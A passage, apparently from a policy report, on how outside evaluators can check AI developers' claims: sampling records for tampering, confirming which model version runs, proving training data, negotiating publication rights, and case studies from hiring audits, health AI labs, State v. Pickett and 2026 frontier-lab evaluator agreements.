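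Suppose someone has altered a share p of the records, and the reviewer recognises every alteration. The probability that n random records include at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of records altered | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
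| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3% |

The number needed is roughly three divided by the share altered. If the reviewer recognises only half of the alterations, it doubles.

The smallest share of altered records an evaluator should try to detect depends on the claim being checked. Suppose the system really found 400 of the 500 nodules in the developer's 5,000 test images, a sensitivity of 80%. If someone relabelled 50 of the missed X-rays (1% of the test images) as clear, sensitivity would rise to 89% (400 of 450). Relabelling five (0.1%) would raise it by less than one point, so a sample of 300 test images is probably enough to check the overall figure. But if all five came from portable scanners, where the system found 60 of 80 nodules, sensitivity on those scanners would rise from 75% to 80%. To check that figure, an evaluator should take a separate sample of images from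 portable scanners.

Checking all 300 records at a few hospitals would reduce travel, but if one of the 40 hospitals supplied all the altered images, an evaluator who visited four at random would have a 90% chance of missing that hospital. Spreading the sample across the whole collection avoids this, but the evaluator then needs help from nearly every hospital.

Original records can also expose errors in a dataset that is internally consistent. In the Applied Therapeutics trial, at least 19 patients at one site received too little of the drug because a supplier had mislabelled it. The company reported the planned doses to the FDA, and inspectors found the error when they visited the site.

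Sampling from the developer's list cannot find records that the developer left out. If the developer dropped 500 difficult X-rays before making the commitment, the evaluator would not find them even by checking every record on the list. The evaluator also has to take random X-rays from the hospitals' own records of what they sent and look for them in the developer's list. If 1% of the X-rays sent are missing from that list, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing X-ray.

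Some gaps will have innocent explanations, such as unreadable images or patients who withdrew their consent. The developer should therefore record its rules for excluding images before it applies them. A hospital missing from the list is harder to detect, though the developer's payments for data may reveal it.

### Confirming which version is running

If the X-ray system runs on a hospital's own computers, staff can fingerprint the installed files and compare the result with the fingerprint of the code the developer published. They should include the settings, since a new alarm threshold changes the results without changing the weights.

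If the system runs on the developer's server, the hospital can save 100 X-rays with the exact scores the tested version gave them, then resubmit the X-rays each month. Different scores suggest a different version. The hospital should compare scores and not just final answers, because final answers were useless for catching skilled deception in the substituted-answers experiment. It should also mix the 100 X-rays into its ordinary work, because a server that recognised them could send them to the old version.

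Language models are harder to check because they may answer the same question differently each time. *KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. The test detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. It compares a suspect service with the official one, so it can detect a dishonest reseller but not a developer that changes the official model.

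*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a harder case where a provider sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If the share were 5% and every substituted answer were recognisable, 59 requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a single answer seldom identifies a model, and a harmless change, such as a different setting for how varied the answers are, can look like a substitution.

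Protected hardware can sign a statement of which model produced an answer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record that ties each grant application's score to the exact model, scoring rules and text. Microsoft already has a service that identifies approved models in a similar way. Such a record shows that the declared model ran, but not that its score was fair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the hardware checks that cloud companies use and checks that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips. A hospital checking an X-ray product can probably accept the checks that cloud companies use.

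### Proving which data produced the model

None of these checks proves that the developer trained its model on the data it committed to. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that gives an outsider convincing evidence of which data produced a set of weights. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just learned from, and one of the paper's methods uses this to let an evaluator check whether the model trained on particular examples at about the stated time.

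Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this approach does not reliably detect extra data that the developer failed to declare. That is a serious weakness for the X-ray system, since the undeclared data could be the test images. Their own method keeps a record while the model learns:

1. At each training step, software records fingerprints of the model before the step, the examples used and the model after it.
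2. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed.
3. It repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks that the results match.
4. An evaluator later checks the whole record and confirms that it leads to the finished model.

The third step's chance of catching falsification is calculated the same way as for tracing X-rays. Used alone, it would have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 300 steps but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step.

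Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to meaningfully affect a model. Training took at most 19% longer in their main speed tests, which used two processors. Many X-ray models are smaller than these language models, so size should not be an obstacle.

The fast version of the method assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised checking program on its own computer, but a determined company might be able to. Recording also has to begin before training, so the method cannot help with a product already on sale.

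*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for research on how to prove that a developer had not used certain data. Evaluators can now use a complete training record to determine whether exact copies of the data were used. To find resized or otherwise altered copies, they also need perceptual fingerprints.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust the checking program, but it is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition model. Training the X-ray model on its million images ten times, in batches of 100, would take 100,000 steps, and proving them one after another at that rate would take nearly three years. Liang and colleagues avoid this delay by proving only how the finished model performs, which doesn't show what data it was trained on. Recording the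 training as it happens is much more practical for the X-ray developer's next version.

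## Choosing evaluators and securing their right to publish

An evaluator may test the X-ray system on genuine data under a contract with the developer that forbids disclosing the result. Regulators get their powers from the law, but a hired auditor, or a hospital that licenses the software, has to negotiate the right to publish. The best time to negotiate is before the work starts, when the evaluator can still refuse it.

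| Term | Developer's reason | Evaluator's reason | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | To keep out competitors and unqualified people | A developer may pick someone lenient | The buyer selects; the developer may object only to a specific conflict of interest |
| Who pays | Nobody else may be willing to | A paying client can take its next contract elsewhere | A fixed fee, which a third party holds from the start |
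| Work for competitors | Evaluators may carry ideas to a rival | Few people have the skills, and they need several clients | A six-month bar on helping rivals build products, but not on evaluating them |
| What the evaluator may publish | Reports can reveal trade secrets | Readers can't judge a finding without the method and numbers | Everything except specific marked passages |
| Who decides on redactions | The developer knows best what a rival could use | The developer may remove whatever is embarrassing | A neutral person |
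| How fast | The developer needs time to correct errors and fix faults | The product may change before the report appears | Ten working days for each stage |
| Who settles disputes | A public lawsuit could expose the secret | An academic group can't afford a lawsuit | The same neutral person, in private |

The compromise on competitors matters more in small markets. If four companies sell lung-nodule software and each bars its evaluator from working with the others for a year, an evaluator can examine each product only once every four years, and nobody can compare the products on the same patients. The bar should cover only the individuals who saw the confidential files, since a university can't reasonably promise that none of its radiologists will advise another company.

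Payment creates a conflict of interest even when everyone is honest. An auditor that gets 40% of its income from the X-ray developer will find it hard to write a report that might end the relationship. If a third party holds the fee, the auditor is sure to be paid for this report but could still lose the next contract. Buyers can reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator themselves and sharing the cost. For example, ten hospitals could each pay $15,000 towards a $150,000 evaluation.

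A paid evaluation can still be informative. Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using short games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to check its software for discrimination. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers examined the source code, found that the software met the standard the company claimed to follow, and published their methods. But four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, so readers have to decide how independent the account is.

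### Hiring audits in New York City

Under a 2021 New York City law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

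The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool selects the best candidates from either group.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers, and they found them for 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published an audit is exempt, uses no such tool or is hiding a bad result.

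Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a worse result could also have avoided publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply. Unreported drug trials create the same problem, but here there is no register to show how many audits took place.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology also cites the law as a warning in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, saying its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

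Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

A better law would define its scope by what the tool does, such as ranking or rejecting candidates, so that an employer couldn't exempt itself by saying a manager makes the final decision. It would also require auditors to register each audit before starting it. The city could then ask about any audit that never produced a summary.

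### Assurance laboratories for health AI

Specialist laboratories could spare each hospital from having to find its own evaluator. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a public-private partnership run a network of laboratories to test medical AI and report how it performs for different groups of patients. The paper's authors included officials from the FDA and ONC, and leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of hospitals, technology companies and others.

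Small hospitals would benefit most clearly, because they have too few cases for a precise test of their own and a laboratory could pool records from 20 hospitals. The developer would also have to negotiate confidentiality only once.

Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies and health systems could be judging their competitors' products. The concern is reasonable, because some of the coalition's members develop AI themselves. A start-up might have to send its X-ray system to a laboratory at a hospital that is building a rival one. The hospital could learn from the product, delay the test or choose cases that favour its own system.

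The coalition's draft certification rules, announced later that year, would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and to protect the developers' intellectual property. Disclosure helps a buyer interpret a report, but it does little for a start-up once a rival has access to its product. A stricter rule would prevent a laboratory from testing any product that competes with one its owner sells or is developing.

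Another objection is that a laboratory's patients may not resemble a hospital's. For example, a single laboratory result would not have revealed that Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. Longhurst, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Call for Artificial Intelligence Implementation Science Centers to Evaluate Clinical Effectiveness* that evaluators should study how AI works in actual care, including what staff do with its output. Laboratories are still useful for rejecting poor products early, but a hospital should not let their approval replace a silent test.

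### Contracts that stopped hospitals from talking

Deployers find many faults that laboratory tests would miss, but their contracts have sometimes stopped them from discussing these faults. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and major sellers of electronic health record software, and ten of them had a confidentiality clause that could cover large amounts of information. Under such a clause, a doctor who noticed that a screen displayed the wrong dose might have been unable to show the screen to colleagues at another hospital.

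Congress restricted these clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC issued detailed rules in 2020. A developer of certified health-record software may not restrict what people say about the software's usability, security or ability to exchange data, about users' experiences with it, or about the developer's business practices. Protection is strongest for reports of hazards and adverse events to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient-safety organisations, which the developer can't restrict at all. A developer also may not enforce an older contract that breaks the rules.

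Developers can still limit what their own staff and contractors disclose, restrict discussion of parts that users never see, such as source code, and keep products confidential during development. Users may generally share screenshots, but the developer can forbid them to alter the images or reveal patients' information.

This division makes sense for AI too. A hospital learns about a system's alarms, errors and delays by using it, and publishing them does little to help a rival copy the product. The labelling instructions and weights would help a rival more, but a hospital seldom needs to discuss them.

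The rules apply only to developers in ONC's certification programme, which normally excludes companies that sell only X-ray software. A hospital buying such software has to put similar wording in its contract. It should also remove any clause that requires the developer's consent to publish test results, since the developer could then approve the good results and block the rest.

### *State v. Pickett* and the terms of looking at code

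In criminal cases, the person with the most reason to question a system may have no contract with its developer. Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Corey Pickett of taking part in a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Part of their evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code so their expert could challenge its reliability.

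The developer, Cybergenetics, regarded the code as a trade secret but offered to let the expert read it under supervision, on condition that the expert took only handwritten notes and accepted liability of $1 million for mishandling it. The program has about 170,000 lines. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that someone could read ten lines an hour, so reading them all would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. Perlin used this estimate to argue that inspection was impractical, but it also shows why an expert needs to search and test code on a computer instead of copying parts of it by hand.

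The prosecution in New Jersey argued that the expert could rely on published studies. Cen, Ismael and Zheng point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a California appeals court had accepted much the same argument about TrueAllele in 2015. The New Jersey court noticed that Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. Using the developer's own studies as a reason to prevent an independent check of them would have been circular.

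The defence could also point to FST, a similar DNA program that New York City had used. Cen and colleagues explain that experts who examined FST's code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence. This was not in the description of the method, and later work showed that the omission could overstate the evidence against a defendant.

The New Jersey appeals court ruled in February 2021 that Pickett's expert must get the source code and related documents under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. It told judges facing such requests to consider four things:

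- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other relevant facts of the case

The court left the detailed terms to the trial judge. The ruling doesn't mean a defendant can publish the code, or that TrueAllele is unreliable. It binds only New Jersey courts and concerns novel scientific evidence in a criminal trial, so a hospital couldn't cite it to demand an X-ray developer's files.

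The court's approach would still work in a contract. The evaluator explains what a file is needed for, asks for no more than that, and can use it properly once the safeguards are in place. Liability should match the harm a breach causes, up to an amount the evaluator can insure. A fixed sum of $1 million could deter careful university experts as much as careless ones.

### The 2026 dispute at general-purpose AI companies

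Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models are now negotiating the same terms with evaluators who work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

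According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk. This overlap is probably larger for these models than for the X-ray system, whose error rates reveal little about how to build it.

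*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

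On 15 October, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic published terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR access like an employee's and says METR will publish its results. Anthropic says some details will be kept secret because they could help malicious people or are commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

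The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

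The terms also let METR publish conclusions that Anthropic might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, the terms did not give readers enough evidence to check METR's conclusions.

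OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data. The arrangement has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and publishing results.

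Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

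Apollo Research has a further restriction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics say this is much less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships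 with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Others doubt that people who share an office with a company can judge it impartially. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

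METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships with them. This is a strong argument for letting someone else decide what can be redacted. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

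### A workable publication clause

A contract for evaluating the X-ray system could handle publication as follows:

1. The evaluator sends the developer the complete draft. Within ten working days, the developer may correct errors and mark specific passages as trade secrets. For each passage, it explains what the secret is and how a competitor could use it.
2. The evaluator accepts each request, rewrites the passage or disputes the request. Lost sales from a bad result are not a valid reason for a redaction.
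3. A neutral person rules on disputed passages within another ten working days, after reading the unredacted draft. Both sides choose this person before the evaluation starts and pay half the fee each.
4. The evaluator publishes on the next working day. If the developer has missed its deadline, it loses the right to request redactions. If the neutral person is late, the disputed passages stay out until the ruling and everything else appears.
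5. Nobody may withhold the overall finding, which includes the claim, the version, the number of cases, the main result and whether the claim held.
6. The report states what was removed, at whose request and why, and whether any conclusion depends on it.

The neutral person could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, as long as neither has worked for the developer or its competitors. The EMA does something similar when it rules on the redactions companies propose to trial reports. At $500 an hour, 20 hours of work would cost $10,000, which is small compared with the cost of a $150,000 evaluation.

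The clause needs exceptions for information that the developer has no right to release. The evaluator must always remove details that could identify patients. If the report describes an exploitable security weakness, the neutral person can delay publication of that passage for a fixed period while the developer fixes the weakness. The evaluator must also be free to warn the regulator and the hospitals that use the system about an urgent danger, without waiting for anyone's ruling.

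METR (2026) offers a useful model for the sixth step. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from the Claude Opus 4.6 model, it examined the stated reason for each of five redactions. Four were labelled intellectual property, and METR said one of those was really just commercially sensitive. Readers could not see the redacted text, but they could read an outsider's judgment of whether the labels were fair.

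Suppose the evaluator finds that the X-ray system catches 84% of nodules at a new hospital, not the 90% claimed in the brochure, and only 75% on portable scanners. The developer asks to remove the list of its 40 source hospitals, a paragraph on how its radiologists label faint nodules, and the portable-scanner figure. The neutral person allows the first two removals and rejects the third, because a competitor can't build anything with that figure. The published report includes both percentages, the number of cases behind them, and this note: "At the developer's request, we removed the names of 40 hospitals and one paragraph on labelling methods. Neither removal affects our finding."
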